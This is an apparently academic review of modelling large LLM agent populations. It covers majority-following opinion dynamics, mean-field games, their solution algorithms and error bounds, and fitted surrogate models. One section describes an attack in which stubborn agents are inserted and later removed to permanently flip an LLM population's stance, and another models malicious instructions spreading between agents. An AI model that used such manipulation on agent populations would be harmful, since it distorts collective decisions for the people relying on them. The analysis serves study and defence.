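Agents on a public forum may see what the whole population thinks, not just what a few partners do. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studied this case with agents that had no memory and no reward for agreeing. Each agent held one of two opinions with meaningless names. At each step, a randomly chosen agent received a list of all the others' opinions and then chose which opinion to hold.

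Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for an even split. For nearly all the LLMs tested, the probability of choosing the first opinion roughly followed the curve

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is zero they choose at random, and if it is very large they follow even the smallest majority.

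The rate equation takes one step. Count the first opinion as +1 and the second as −1. The chosen agent's new opinion is then, on average, P − (1 − P) = tanh(βm), and it replaces an opinion that averages m. Hence

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m,

where one unit of time is N updates. The fixed points satisfy m = tanh(βm), an equation that physicists also use for a simple model of a magnet.

An even split, m = 0, is always a fixed point. When m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so a small majority changes at a rate of about (β − 1)m. It shrinks if β is below the consensus threshold of 1 and grows if β is above it. With β = 0.8, m = 0 is the only fixed point. With β = 1.5, the even split is unstable, and a small majority grows until m is about 0.86 or −0.86, depending on which opinion starts ahead. In either case, about 93% of agents end up holding one opinion and 7% the other.

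### Why agreement can fail in large groups

A lasting majority of 93% is not unanimity. For larger β, the share of dissenters at the fixed point is about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters is Ne^(−2β). De Marzo and colleagues show that a group reaches unanimity quickly only while this number is no more than about one, which gives the condition

β > ½ log N.

With β = 2, for example, about 2% of agents dissent at any time. In a group of 50 that is about one agent, so there will soon be a moment when nobody dissents. In a group of 1,000 it is about 21 agents, and the chance that none of them dissents at a given moment is less than one in 100 million.

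For most of the LLMs, β also fell as the list of opinions grew. The critical group size is where the falling β meets the rising threshold ½ log N. The researchers estimated it at about 30 for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. They compared these numbers with the roughly 200 people who can keep up personal relationships without formal institutions.

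Larger groups thus find it harder to agree when agents see everyone's opinion, but in most naming games they agree as reliably as small ones. In the naming game, an agent that remembers five matches in a row usually repeats the word almost without fail, so unanimity sustains itself. When agents instead choose afresh from a list of everyone's opinions, each always has some chance of dissenting, so larger groups tend to have more dissenters.

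### Do the agents miscount?

Itkin measured β again with six LLMs, including newer ones, and concluded that a finite critical size comes from misreading long lists. He found no decline in β with Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek. β declined with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3, but only because those agents missed narrow majorities. They recognised a three-to-one majority in lists of any length. When Itkin added the number of supporters of each opinion to the prompt, both the decline and the critical size disappeared for GPT-4o.

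Other evidence suggests that the LLMs can count but do not always do so. De Marzo and colleagues asked LLMs directly which of two letters was more common in a list. When the two were almost equally common, GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the worst at following a majority of opinions, did better than GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best. Most models also lost little or no accuracy on longer lists. Similarly, when Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, as a control, its accuracy did not decline with the length of the list. So GPT-4o seems able to find the majority when asked to, but less likely to do so when asked for its own opinion. In either case, an operator can change how a large group behaves by adding one line to the prompt.

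Itkin's critical size is the group size at which β falls below 1, so that no majority lasts. It is about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3. These figures are not comparable with the earlier critical sizes, which are for unanimity. DeepSeek's β stays at about 1.9 for any group size, so its critical size is infinite by Itkin's criterion, and a million agents would keep a majority of about 97%. But the condition for unanimity fails above e^(2 × 1.9), or about 45 agents. Only models that follow the slightest majority, as Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 seem to, would reach unanimity at any size.

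### When the majority overrides a preference

Most real choices are not between meaningless names. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, add a bias h towards one opinion, so that the fixed points satisfy

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

They fitted β and h for nine LLMs and 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". If β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, a population can remain stuck on the opinion its agents would not choose by themselves. The largest bias that allows this is

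√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

Suppose β = 2 and the bias towards opinion A is 0.2, which is below the limit of 0.27. An agent that sees an even split then chooses A with probability 0.69. The population has two stable states, one with 99% for A and one with 94% for B. It reaches the second only if it starts with more than 72% for B, so a population that starts with 60% for B still moves to A. With a bias of 0.3, which is above the limit, every population would end up with A.

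In the experiments, more than 60% of the opinion pairs were below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. The researchers then started populations with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs for which populations stayed with that opinion from those for which they recovered.

An attacker can exploit this by adding stubborn agents that never change their opinion and removing them once the majority has switched. With 35 stubborn agents added to 50 ordinary ones, a Gemma population switched its position on gender identity and did not switch back after they were removed. On renewable energy, which was above the limit, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

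To predict the tipping point, the researchers replace m in the agents' response with the average over all agents, including the stubborn ones. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, their formula implies that moving the population from A to B takes about 40 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones, but moving it back takes only about 4. So an operator who notices such an attack may be able to reverse it with far fewer agents than the attacker needed. Predicted and observed tipping points agreed well on average across the nine LLMs.

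Agents can agree without influencing one another. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed LLM agents on a square grid where they responded to their neighbours, and estimated bias and conformity separately. In the models he analysed, bias was much stronger than conformity, so the agents agreed mainly because they already had the same preference. Such a population has no tipping point of the kind described above, and stubborn agents would have little lasting effect on it. A modeller can distinguish conformity from shared bias by showing single agents made-up majorities of different sizes and measuring how much their choices change.

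## Modelling agents that optimise against the population

Some agents work out what serves them best given what everyone else is going to do, whereas imitators respond to what others have already done. A purchasing agent might optimise in this way if its owner gives it a clear cost to minimise. Such agents are harder to model than imitators because each one's best choice depends on the choices of others who are making the same calculation. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, but finding one is rarely feasible when the model tracks thousands of agents separately.

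In the mid-2000s, Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, and independently Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, simplified the problem by introducing mean-field games. In a very large population, one agent's choice barely affects the population as a whole. A modeller can therefore take the population's behaviour as given, solve a single agent's problem against it, and then require that the population behave as it would if every agent used that solution. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) describes one of the earliest examples, a meeting that starts only when a certain share of the participants has arrived. People want to be neither late nor early, so they need to predict the actual starting time. It depends on how arrivals are distributed across the whole group, so nobody needs to predict what any particular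 colleague will do.

### One agent against the crowd

Most current work for computer agents uses discrete time steps. At step t, an agent is in a state s and takes an action a. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. The population distribution νₜ gives the share of agents in each combination of state and action. An agent's reward rₜ(s, a, νₜ) can depend on this distribution, and so can the probabilities of its next state. If the population follows the path ν, an agent with policy π expects a total reward of

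J(π; ν) = E[Σₜ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ, νₜ)].

A best response to ν is a policy that maximises J while ν stays fixed. Let ν^π be the path that results when every agent uses π. Then π is an equilibrium if it is a best response to ν^π, which makes it a fixed point of the map from each policy to the best responses to the path it produces. Guo and Laurière prove that at least one equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states, actions and steps, and if rewards and transition probabilities change continuously with ν.

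The policy depends only on the agent's own state and the time. An infinite population without common shocks follows a predictable path, so an agent does not have to watch the population the way the majority-followers in the forum experiments did.

Guo and Laurière use an epidemic model that can also describe how malicious instructions spread between AI agents. Suppose each agent is either clean or compromised. At each step, a clean agent can screen its messages, which protects it completely but carries a penalty of 0.25. If it doesn't, it becomes compromised with probability 0.8i, where i is the share of agents already compromised. A compromised agent incurs a penalty of 1 per step and recovers with probability 0.2. Agents minimise their average penalty over a long period.

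An agent that always screens loses 0.25 per step. When a share i of the population is compromised, an agent that never screens spends a share 0.8i/(0.8i + 0.2) of its time compromised, which is also its average loss per step. The two losses are equal when i is 1/12, or about 8.3%, and screening is the better choice only above that level. At 1/12 agents are indifferent, and i stays there if clean agents screen 8/11 of the time, or about 73%, so this is an equilibrium. In the only other steady equilibrium, nobody is compromised and nobody screens, but a few compromised agents would be enough to upset it.

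### Solving the game by repetition

The basic algorithm follows the definition:

1. Guess the population's path.
2. Find a best response to it.
3. Compute the path that results if every agent uses that response.
4. Return to step 2 with the new path, and stop when it no longer changes.

Krusell and Smith's procedure for household savings has the same structure. Step 2 is an ordinary one-agent problem, which a program can solve by working backwards from the last step. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the best action at the next step:

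Qₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s, a, νₜ) + Σₛ′ Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ) · maxₐ′ Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′).

This works because the population is held fixed during the calculation. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that the same shortcut is wrong when all agents learn at once, although people often use it to justify training each agent as if the others were part of a fixed environment.

A mean-field model can take much less computing time than one that models each player. Guo and Laurière compared the two on a small road network with 50 vehicles. Twenty rounds of a standard method that models each player took about 120 seconds. Twenty rounds on the mean-field version took 0.076 seconds, and this time hardly changed with the number of vehicles. They did not match the two methods for accuracy.

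Plain repetition often fails to converge, however. In the screening example, suppose the first guess is that 5% of agents are compromised. The best response is not to screen, but if nobody screens, the share rises to 75%. The best response is then to always screen, which leaves hardly any agents compromised, so the next best response is again not to screen. The algorithm alternates between these extremes forever, because a small change in the population can reverse the best response.

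Fictitious play reduces the swings by having agents respond to the average of all past rounds instead of only the latest one. Suppose agents choose between two identical servers, and the delay on each server is proportional to the share of agents using it. In equilibrium, half of them use each. If the first guess is 60% on server A, responding only to the latest round sends everyone to B, then everyone to A, back and forth. With fictitious play, the average share on A goes from 60% to 30%, 53%, 40%, 52%, 43% and 51%. It still overshoots, but the swings shrink because each new response has less weight in the average.

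Researchers have proved that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges when crowding makes an action less attractive and the crowd affects only rewards, not the movement between states. The screening example violates the second condition. Fictitious play gets the average compromised share right, at about 8.3%, by averaging one round at 75% with every eight near zero. But a policy computed from the averaged choices of clean agents screens 97% of the time, not 73%. If all agents adopted it, the attack would die out and they would keep screening when they no longer needed to. Guo and Laurière explain that, in general, averaging the paths produced by different policies need not give a path that any averaged policy reproduces.

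Another remedy is damping, which moves the population only a fraction of the way towards each new response. It is often combined with a softmax response, in which agents are more likely, but not certain, to choose better actions. The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. For two servers whose cost is c times their load, Guo and Laurière show that the procedure converges if the fraction is below 2/(1 + c/(2τ)), which is a third when c = 1 and τ = 0.1. The result generally differs slightly from the true equilibrium, because softmax agents sometimes choose the worse action.

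Damping cannot always help when agents gain by choosing what others choose. If the reward for an option is c times the share choosing it, and m is the lead of one option over the other, a softmax agent with temperature τ chooses the leading option with probability ½[1 + tanh(cm/2τ)]. De Marzo and colleagues fitted this curve to LLM agents that follow a majority, with c/2τ as the majority force. Above a majority force of 1, no amount of damping makes the algorithm settle at an even split. A modeller therefore can't distinguish optimisers from imitators by this curve alone. She can test for the difference by changing the reward for agreeing, which should change the majority force of optimisers but not of pure imitators.

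To check whether an algorithm has converged, modellers compute the policy's exploitability, which is the most that one agent could gain by switching while everyone else continues to use the policy:

max over π′ of J(π′; ν^π) − J(π; ν^π).

Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium and positive otherwise. In the two-server game, if everyone uses A, an agent that switches to B reduces its cost from 1 to 0, so the exploitability is 1. If each agent uses A with probability 0.6, the average cost is 0.52 and an agent that switches to B has a cost of 0.4, so the exploitability is 0.12. For the last average in the fictitious-play sequence, the exploitability is about 0.015.

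Guo and Laurière compared the exploitability of several methods on a simulated crowd whose members move around a room and are penalised for crowding. After 1,000 rounds, plain repetition was still oscillating at high exploitability. The best method was online mirror descent, which adds up the estimated value of each action over all rounds and favours the actions with the highest totals. It reduced exploitability to 0.0077, or to 0.00075 when movements were partly random. But when the crowding penalty was ten times as large, the same method with the same step size remained highly exploitable. A step size one-tenth as large brought exploitability down to 0.66, and softmax fictitious play reached 0.53. When movements were also partly random, ordinary fictitious play did best, at 0.17. A method that worked on one problem may therefore fail on a similar one, so modellers should compute exploitability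 each time.

She can also apply the measure to real agents by holding a test population's behaviour fixed and training one agent to do as well as possible against it. A large gain shows that the others are not optimising, at least not for the reward she has assumed, so a mean-field game would be the wrong model.

### Selfish agents and a planner

Equilibrium behaviour can be bad for everyone. In the classic example, from the economist Arthur Pigou, two roads connect the same places. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes p hours, where p is the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower, so selfish drivers all take it, and everyone's trip takes an hour.

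A planner who could assign drivers to roads would minimise the average cost,

p · p + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − p + p².

The average travel time is lowest at p = 1/2, where half the drivers take 1 and half take 0.5, for an average of 0.75. When drivers choose selfishly, the average is a third higher and no driver has a shorter trip.

In the planner's problem, called mean-field control, the planner chooses π for everyone, so the crowd ν^π changes with it. In a mean-field game, each agent instead maximises J(π; ν^π) over its own policy with the crowd held fixed. The planner's solution is therefore usually not an equilibrium. At the even split, for example, a driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching, and the exploitability is 0.25.

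A toll can make the two solutions coincide. An extra driver on the narrow road delays the others by p in total, and selfish drivers ignore this. If the toll equals p, the travel time and toll on the narrow road add up to 2p, and drivers use it until 2p = 1, which gives the even split. Each driver's travel time plus any toll is still 1, so drivers benefit only if they get the revenue back.

Pigou's roads also show that a population can have low exploitability without being close to equilibrium. If each driver takes the narrow road with probability p, the exploitability is (1 − p)². At p = 0.9 it is only 0.01, but a modeller who used this solution to predict traffic on the wide road would put 10% of drivers there, when at equilibrium there are none.

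Whether to model a sub-population of AI agents as a game or as a control problem depends on who sets its objective. If one company sends a million delivery agents through the network and cares about their total cost, it is a planner and control applies, but if the agents have separate owners, they are playing a game.

### From an infinite population to a real one

Real populations are finite, so each agent has some influence and the distribution fluctuates. The main theorem of the field is that if N agents all use the equilibrium policy of the mean-field game, the most any one of them could gain by deviating goes to zero as N grows. In Guo and Laurière's version, rewards must change continuously with the distribution, and the distribution must not affect how agents move between states. The theorem covers only deviations to policies that use the agent's own state and the time, so it gives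 no guarantee against an agent that watches the others.

Under stronger smoothness conditions, the possible gain is of order 1/√N. Huang, Malhamé and Caines were the first to prove this rate for a general class of continuous-time games, according to Djete and Touzi's *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026). *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (2026) proves the same rate for agents that are risk-averse and optimise imperfectly, assumptions that describe many LLM agents more realistically.

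An example shows where the 1/√N comes from. Suppose a shared server answers in 1 second while at most half the agents use it, and takes another 0.1 seconds for each percentage point above half. A private server always takes 1 second. In the infinite population, it is an equilibrium for each agent to use the shared server with probability one half, because the load is then exactly at capacity and both servers take 1 second. In a finite population, the load varies by chance. It exceeds capacity about half the time, which slows the shared server, but the server doesn't speed up when the load is below capacity. An agent would therefore do better to always use the private server, saving about 0.11 seconds on average with 100 agents and about 0.01 with 10,000.

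This calculation assumes that the agents choose independently, but copies of one LLM often deviate together. If their choices have a correlation of 0.05, the load on the shared server keeps varying by about 11 percentage points however many agents there are. Assuming this variation is approximately normal, the possible saving stays at roughly 0.3 seconds. This error floor is higher than the total error with 100 independent agents.

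The usual guarantees also bound only the average gain from deviating, so a few agents could still gain a lot. Djete and Touzi prove a bound that holds for every agent, regardless of starting state, under a strong smoothness condition. Under the more standard condition, their bound excludes agents with extreme starting states, though it covers a wider range of states as the population grows. An agent with an exceptionally large budget may therefore have reasons to deviate that a typical agent lacks.

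The number of time steps can matter more than any of this. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove that over H steps the exploitability in the finite game is at most of order

H² · (1 − L^H) / ((1 − L) · √N).

L measures how much one step can stretch the difference between two population distributions. If L is below 1, differences shrink and the error grows no faster than H². If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with H. Suppose each step doubles a chance imbalance that starts at 1/√N. The imbalance affects a large part of the population after about 10 steps with a million agents and about 15 with a billion.

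Yardim and colleagues show that this is not just a weakness of the proof. They construct games with smooth rewards and dynamics in which the mean-field policy's exploitability is proportional to H unless N is at least of order 2^H. Rewards in these games lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a loss proportional to H is a fixed fraction of the maximum total reward. For 20 steps, 2^H is about a million, and for 50 it is about 10¹⁵.

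They find a similar problem in games without a final step, where each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. If the dynamics do not amplify differences, the error is at most of order 1/√N, times a factor that grows with γ. Otherwise, the error can fall as slowly as N^(−log₂(1/γ)). For γ = 0.99, going from a thousand agents to a million might then reduce the error by only about 10%, compared with 97% at the 1/√N rate.

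Many populations will be far from these worst cases. The modeller should find out whether the population affects only agents' rewards or also which states they move into. The first case is easier, and includes servers that slow down under load, provided that the delay does not change what agents can do next. Malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent belong to the second case, which is harder because a small early difference can grow.

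### Several equilibria

A mean-field game can have more than one equilibrium. If agents choose between two file formats and benefit from using the same one as others, it is an equilibrium for all to use either format, and also for half to use each. Lasry and Lions found a condition that rules this out. The crowd must not affect the movement between states, and for any two different distributions ν and ν′,

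Σ [r(s, a, ν) − r(s, a, ν′)] · [ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a)] < 0,

where the sum is over all states and actions. Roughly, rewards must fall where agents crowd in. The two-server game meets the condition, but the file-format game does not.

When there are several equilibria, the one an algorithm finds can depend on where it starts. Guo and Laurière tested this on a game about animals that are safest in a group, with three equally good places to gather, using a method that treats finding an equilibrium as a minimisation problem. When they started it very close to one of the three equilibria, it ended nearest to that equilibrium in 65% to 75% of runs. From further away, this fell to 25% to 45%. Running the method from many starting points is a good way to find possible outcomes, but the share of runs that reach each one does not show how likely a real population is to reach it. To predict that, a modeller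 needs to know how the agents adjust over time, as with the rate equations for naming games.

Yardim and colleagues prove that finding even one equilibrium of a mean-field game is PPAD-complete in general, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game with many players. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for such problems. The result holds even if rewards depend linearly on the population distribution and transitions don't depend on it at all. A mean-field model always removes the dependence on the number of agents, but it is reliably easy to solve only with further structure, such as the Lasry–Lions condition.

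### Shocks and players too large to ignore

An outage or an update to a shared model affects all agents at once, so its effect does not average out, and the population's path remains random even with infinitely many agents. A policy that ignores the current distribution of agents can then perform poorly. Suppose a common shock puts either 70% or 30% of agents on server A, with equal probability, and the rest on server B. An agent that must choose in advance will share its server with 50% of agents on average, while one that checks the load first can always choose the server with 30%.

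Policies for such populations therefore need the distribution as an extra input. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a related case in which agents do not know the exact transition probabilities and prepare for the worst ones in a given range. This also makes the population's path random. The paper proves that an equilibrium policy that varies continuously with the distribution is still nearly optimal in a large finite population, and that equilibria of finite games approach those of the mean-field game. The mean-field approximation can still hold, but each agent needs more information and the modeller has a harder problem to solve.

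A single large player has a similar effect, since its decisions affect everyone. Models with one major player and many minor ones treat the major player's state as a separate variable. The minor players respond to this variable and to the population distribution, while the major player accounts for how its decisions change that distribution.

Suppose one company controls half the vehicles on Pigou's roads and minimises their total travel time, while the other drivers are selfish. The selfish drivers all take the narrow road. The company does best by sending half its fleet along each road, so 75% of all vehicles use the narrow road. The average travel time is 0.875 for the company's vehicles and 0.75 for the selfish drivers. Both would be 1 if the company used only the narrow road, so splitting the fleet helps the company, but it helps the selfish drivers more.

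If several companies of equal size control all the vehicles and each minimises its own total, the outcome lies between the planner's and the selfish one. With K companies, a share K/(K + 1) of vehicles takes the narrow road:

| Number of owners | Share on the narrow road | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.92 |
| One per vehicle, very many vehicles | 100% | 1.00 |

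The number of vehicles does not appear in the formula, so a million AI agents with three owners should be modelled as three players. Modelling them as a mean-field game among a million players would overestimate the average cost by 23%.

### Groups and networks

When agents differ in their goals or abilities, the modeller can give each type its own policy and distribution, as long as each type has enough agents for any one of them to be negligible. This suits agents grouped by base model or shared instructions. An equilibrium of this multi-population game is a set of policies, one per type, each of which is a best response to all the types' distributions together. The algorithms are the same, except that each round needs one best-response calculation per type.

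Graphon games extend this to networks. Each agent has a label u between 0 and 1, and a function G(u, v), the graphon, gives the strength of the connection between agents with labels u and v. An agent then responds to its own weighted summary of the population instead of a common average:

Z(u) = ∫ G(u, v) · m(v) dv,

where m(v) is the average influence of agents with label v. For example, suppose the population has two equal halves, with connections of strength 0.9 within each half and 0.1 between them. If m is 0.8 in one half and 0.2 in the other, agents in the former experience a Z of 0.37 and those in the latter 0.13. If all connections had strength 0.5, everyone would experience 0.25.

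In most earlier discrete-time versions, m depended only on the states of other agents. Amini, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time*, let m depend on the other agents' actions too. They apply the model to traders selling off their portfolios, where each sale lowers the price for others. They prove that an equilibrium exists and give conditions under which it is unique.

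A graphon describes the limit of dense networks, where the number of contacts per agent grows in proportion to the population. It does not describe a sparse network of a million agents with four contacts each, the kind on which random pairing gave the largest errors in the naming game. Other researchers have extended discrete-time graphon games to sparser networks, but the difficulty remains that an agent with four contacts is affected by the quirks of each.

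### Learning which summary to track

The population distribution can be too large to work with. With 1,000 states and 100 actions, it has 100,000 entries, and a policy that must respond to shocks needs all of them as input. But rewards often depend on a much shorter summary. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, train a neural network to find such a summary from recorded data.

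One test of the idea uses a routing game with five origins, five destinations and two layers of four stops in between. There are 25 pairs of origin and destination and 16 routes for each, so the distribution has 400 entries. But delays depend only on how many agents use each of the 56 links, so 56 numbers are enough to determine them. The learner is not given this information; each training record contains one agent's route, its reward and a sample of other agents' routes. The network converts each sampled route into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and predicts the reward from the average.

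Averaging after the conversion is important. A simpler method counts how many agents start at each origin, end at each destination and choose each pair of stops, and feeds these counts to a network. The counts give the load on the 16 middle links but not on the 40 outer ones, because they don't record how many agents from a given origin go to a given first stop. Two populations with identical counts can therefore have different delays, but a network of any size would predict the same delays for both.

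With 200,000 records and 1,024 sampled agents in each, the learned summary predicted rewards better than the counts did, and policies computed from it were closer to equilibrium. It also did better on average than a network of similar size given the full 400-entry distribution. The full distribution contains all the information, but the network had to learn which parts matter from noisy estimates. Makkar and colleagues note that a different design or more training might change this result. Models given the true link loads did best.

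The experiment covers only a single-step game. Makkar and colleagues also prove error bounds for games with many steps, but the algorithm in the proof needs too much computation to run. Longer games are also harder because two populations with the same summary now can have different summaries later. An agent that plans ahead needs a forecast of the summary at every future step, so a summary that predicts current rewards perfectly may still not contain enough information to choose the current action.

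## Fitting a cheap substitute from agents' recorded decisions

A rate equation needs a formula for how agents respond to one another, and a mean-field game needs the reward they optimise. A modeller who has neither can still fit a model to records of what the agents did. She has three options:

- She can keep the LLM but replace the contacts between agents with a short summary of the population, which still costs one LLM call per action.
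- She can replace each agent with a surrogate, a cheap model with few parameters fitted to a few thousand of the agent's decisions.
- She can leave the agents out and fit an equation to the macro variables, using many short simulation runs.

### Keeping the LLM and summarising the population

Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MF-LLM*, used the first option to simulate how users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, react to news. Two LLMs take turns. The policy model receives a user's profile and a summary of the discussion so far, and writes that user's post. After each batch of posts, the mean-field model rewrites the summary. In symbols,

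aᵢ(t) ~ π(sᵢ, M(t)) and M(t+1) = μ(M(t), s(t), a(t)),

where sᵢ is a user's profile, aᵢ the post and M the summary. M is a text that describes, for example, which stance most users take and whether they believe the story. Each simulation starts with real posts, so that the first summary is realistic.

Mi and colleagues trained the policy model to give a high probability to the posts that users really wrote. They trained the mean-field model with an information bottleneck, a method that keeps only those details of the past that help to predict what comes next. It minimises

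KL(μ ‖ r) − β · Σ log π(real post | profile, summary).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. Here it penalises summaries that an untrained LLM, r, would be unlikely to write, which limits how much history a summary can contain. The second term rewards summaries that make the next real posts more probable. The parameter β, which was 2, sets the balance between the two terms.

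The data covered about 5,000 events with 100 to 1,000 users each. Mi and colleagues set aside 4,000 events for training, but 400 were enough. To score the results, they had GPT-4o-mini label real and simulated posts by mood, stance and other features, then compared the two distributions. With a small Qwen model, the divergence was 0.966 when the LLM saw only the profile and the topic, and 0.645 when it also saw the summary. After training, it was 0.512, which is 47% lower than with only the profile and topic.

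In a separate comparison, removing both the summary and the training more than doubled the divergence. Removing only the summary raised it by 56%, and removing only the training raised it by 28%. The version trained without a summary was the best at predicting single real posts, but it did worse at reproducing how the discussion developed.

Larger LLMs also produced less realistic populations, apparently because their simulated users were too alike. With GPT-4o-mini, the divergence was 1.65 even with the summary.

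A summary can also entrench the majority opinion. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that lean slightly towards the majority they read about. If this lean adds 1 percentage point to the majority's expected share at each step, and errors in the summary take away at most half a point, the majority is expected to grow by at least half a point per step until outside news arrives. Reversals of opinion are then rare. Zhang and colleagues gave each active user an opinion state, tracked the distribution of these states as numbers alongside the text, and trained the model to forecast several steps ahead. In long simulations, the divergence fell from 1.249 to 0.309.

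MF-LLM was also given the actual sequence of users who posted, which a real forecaster would not have. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that predicts who will take part. When it chose from a pool of users specific to the event, its divergence was on average 35% lower than MF-LLM's across five Qwen models. With an outside pool, its results on three of the models ranged from about equal to MF-LLM's to 66% worse.

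### Replacing each agent with a fitted rule

A surrogate can be very simple. In one of Itkin's examples, LLM commuters choose between two routes each day after seeing their average past travel time on each. He recorded DeepSeek's choices and fitted the rule

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4Δ)),

where Δ is how much slower the commuter's present route has been. A commuter with Δ = 5 switches with probability 0.88, and one who has seen no difference switches half the time. When 16 surrogates used this rule day after day, their average travel time settled 4.7% above the equilibrium value. In the original study, most LLMs came within 10%.

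Itkin's full recipe has seven steps:

1. Classify the population by what agents perceive and how long they remember. This predicts how the error will change with the number of agents, N.
2. Let simulated agents act at random. If they already reproduce the macro variable of interest, choose another, because this one does not depend on behaviour.
3. Put a few hundred to a few thousand situations to the LLM, using the original simulation's prompts, and record its decisions.
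4. Fit a rule with 2 to 12 parameters to those decisions.
5. Calculate from the rule how low the error can go and how many agents it takes to get there.
6. Simulate populations of surrogates of increasing size.
7. Compare the macro variable with its published value, and the trend in the error with the prediction from step 1.

The fit uses only individual decisions, not the macro variable, so step 7 is an independent test. For EconAgent, a simulated economy of LLM households, the surrogate has two formulas with six weights each, one for the decision to work and one for how much to consume. Six thousand DeepSeek decisions cost $0.67. One to two thousand were enough to reproduce the macro result that interested Itkin, if the surrogate had at least four inputs. With fewer inputs, the error stayed too high no matter how many decisions were used.

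Neural-network surrogates can need far more data. Zheng and colleagues tested one based on a system called Light Society. It learned from 8 million LLM decisions in a simulation of a million agents and was then used to simulate 10 million agents. They note that a new LLM, prompt format or population generally requires new decisions and retraining. The same applies to Itkin's surrogates, but refitting them takes far fewer resources.

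A good surrogate for the agents does not always reproduce the behaviour of the whole system. Itkin fitted traders for a simulated stock market called TwinMarket, and they followed trends and copied their peers as expected. But the simulated prices had none of the extreme swings seen in real markets until he increased the effect of each trade on the price. The recorded decisions contain no information about the size of this effect, so a modeller has to measure it separately.

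### What agents perceive decides whether averaging works

Itkin's central claim is that a modeller can tell from what each agent perceives whether a model that tracks only the population average will work:

| Agents respond to | Error of a model that tracks only the average |
|---|---|
| One signal that everyone shares | Falls as 1/√N |
| A signal shared within each of B communities | Reaches a floor that falls only as B grows |
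| Their own contacts | Depends on the network, and can grow with N if the network becomes denser |

To derive the floor in the second row, let A(g) be the population's average response to a signal g. Suppose that community b reads g + δ_b instead of g, where the misreadings δ_b are independent and have mean zero and variance σ². The coarse model predicts A(g). The true average differs from this by the mean of the B deviations

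D_b = A(g + δ_b) − A(g).

If D has mean m and variance v, the error has mean m and variance v/B. Neither depends on the number of agents, because all agents in a community share the same misreading.

When the response is a straight line, m is zero and the expected size of the error is about 0.8√(v/B) for normally distributed misreadings. For example, if the response has slope 1 and the misreadings have a standard deviation of 0.1, ten communities give an expected error of 0.025, whether they contain a thousand agents or a million. Using 40 communities halves the error.

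When the response is curved, the misreadings do not cancel. For small ones,

A(g + δ) ≈ A(g) + A′(g) · δ + ½A″(g) · δ²,

and averaging over δ gives

m ≈ ½A″(g) · σ² and v ≈ A′(g)² · σ².

The bias m remains however many communities there are, which makes it a curvature floor.

If every agent misreads the signal independently, each is its own community and B equals N. The random part of the error, √(v/N), then shrinks as agents are added until it is as small as the bias. This happens at

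N* = v/m² ≈ 4A′² / (A″² · σ²).

Adding agents beyond N* hardly helps. In the earlier example, agents read a signal of 3 as either 2 or 4 and square it, so their answers deviate from 9 by −5 or 7. These deviations have mean 1 and variance 36, so N* is 36.

Itkin calculated m and N* for the two decisions of the EconAgent households, as fitted to DeepSeek. For the work decision, which levels off sharply as the signal grows, m is 0.018 and N* about 29. These figures imply the following expected errors:

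| Agents | Expected error, work decision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.029 |
| 29 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.018 |
| 3,200 | 0.018 |

The consumption decision is almost linear, and its N* is about 25,000. With 3,200 agents, the random part of its error is still nearly three times the bias, so adding agents still reduces the error. Itkin also estimated N* for the work decision from simulated errors and got about 140, compared with 29 from the formula, so the formula gives only the order of magnitude.

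The curvature floor comes from applying the response to the average signal. A modeller who has measured the spread of misreadings can remove the floor by averaging the response over that spread instead.

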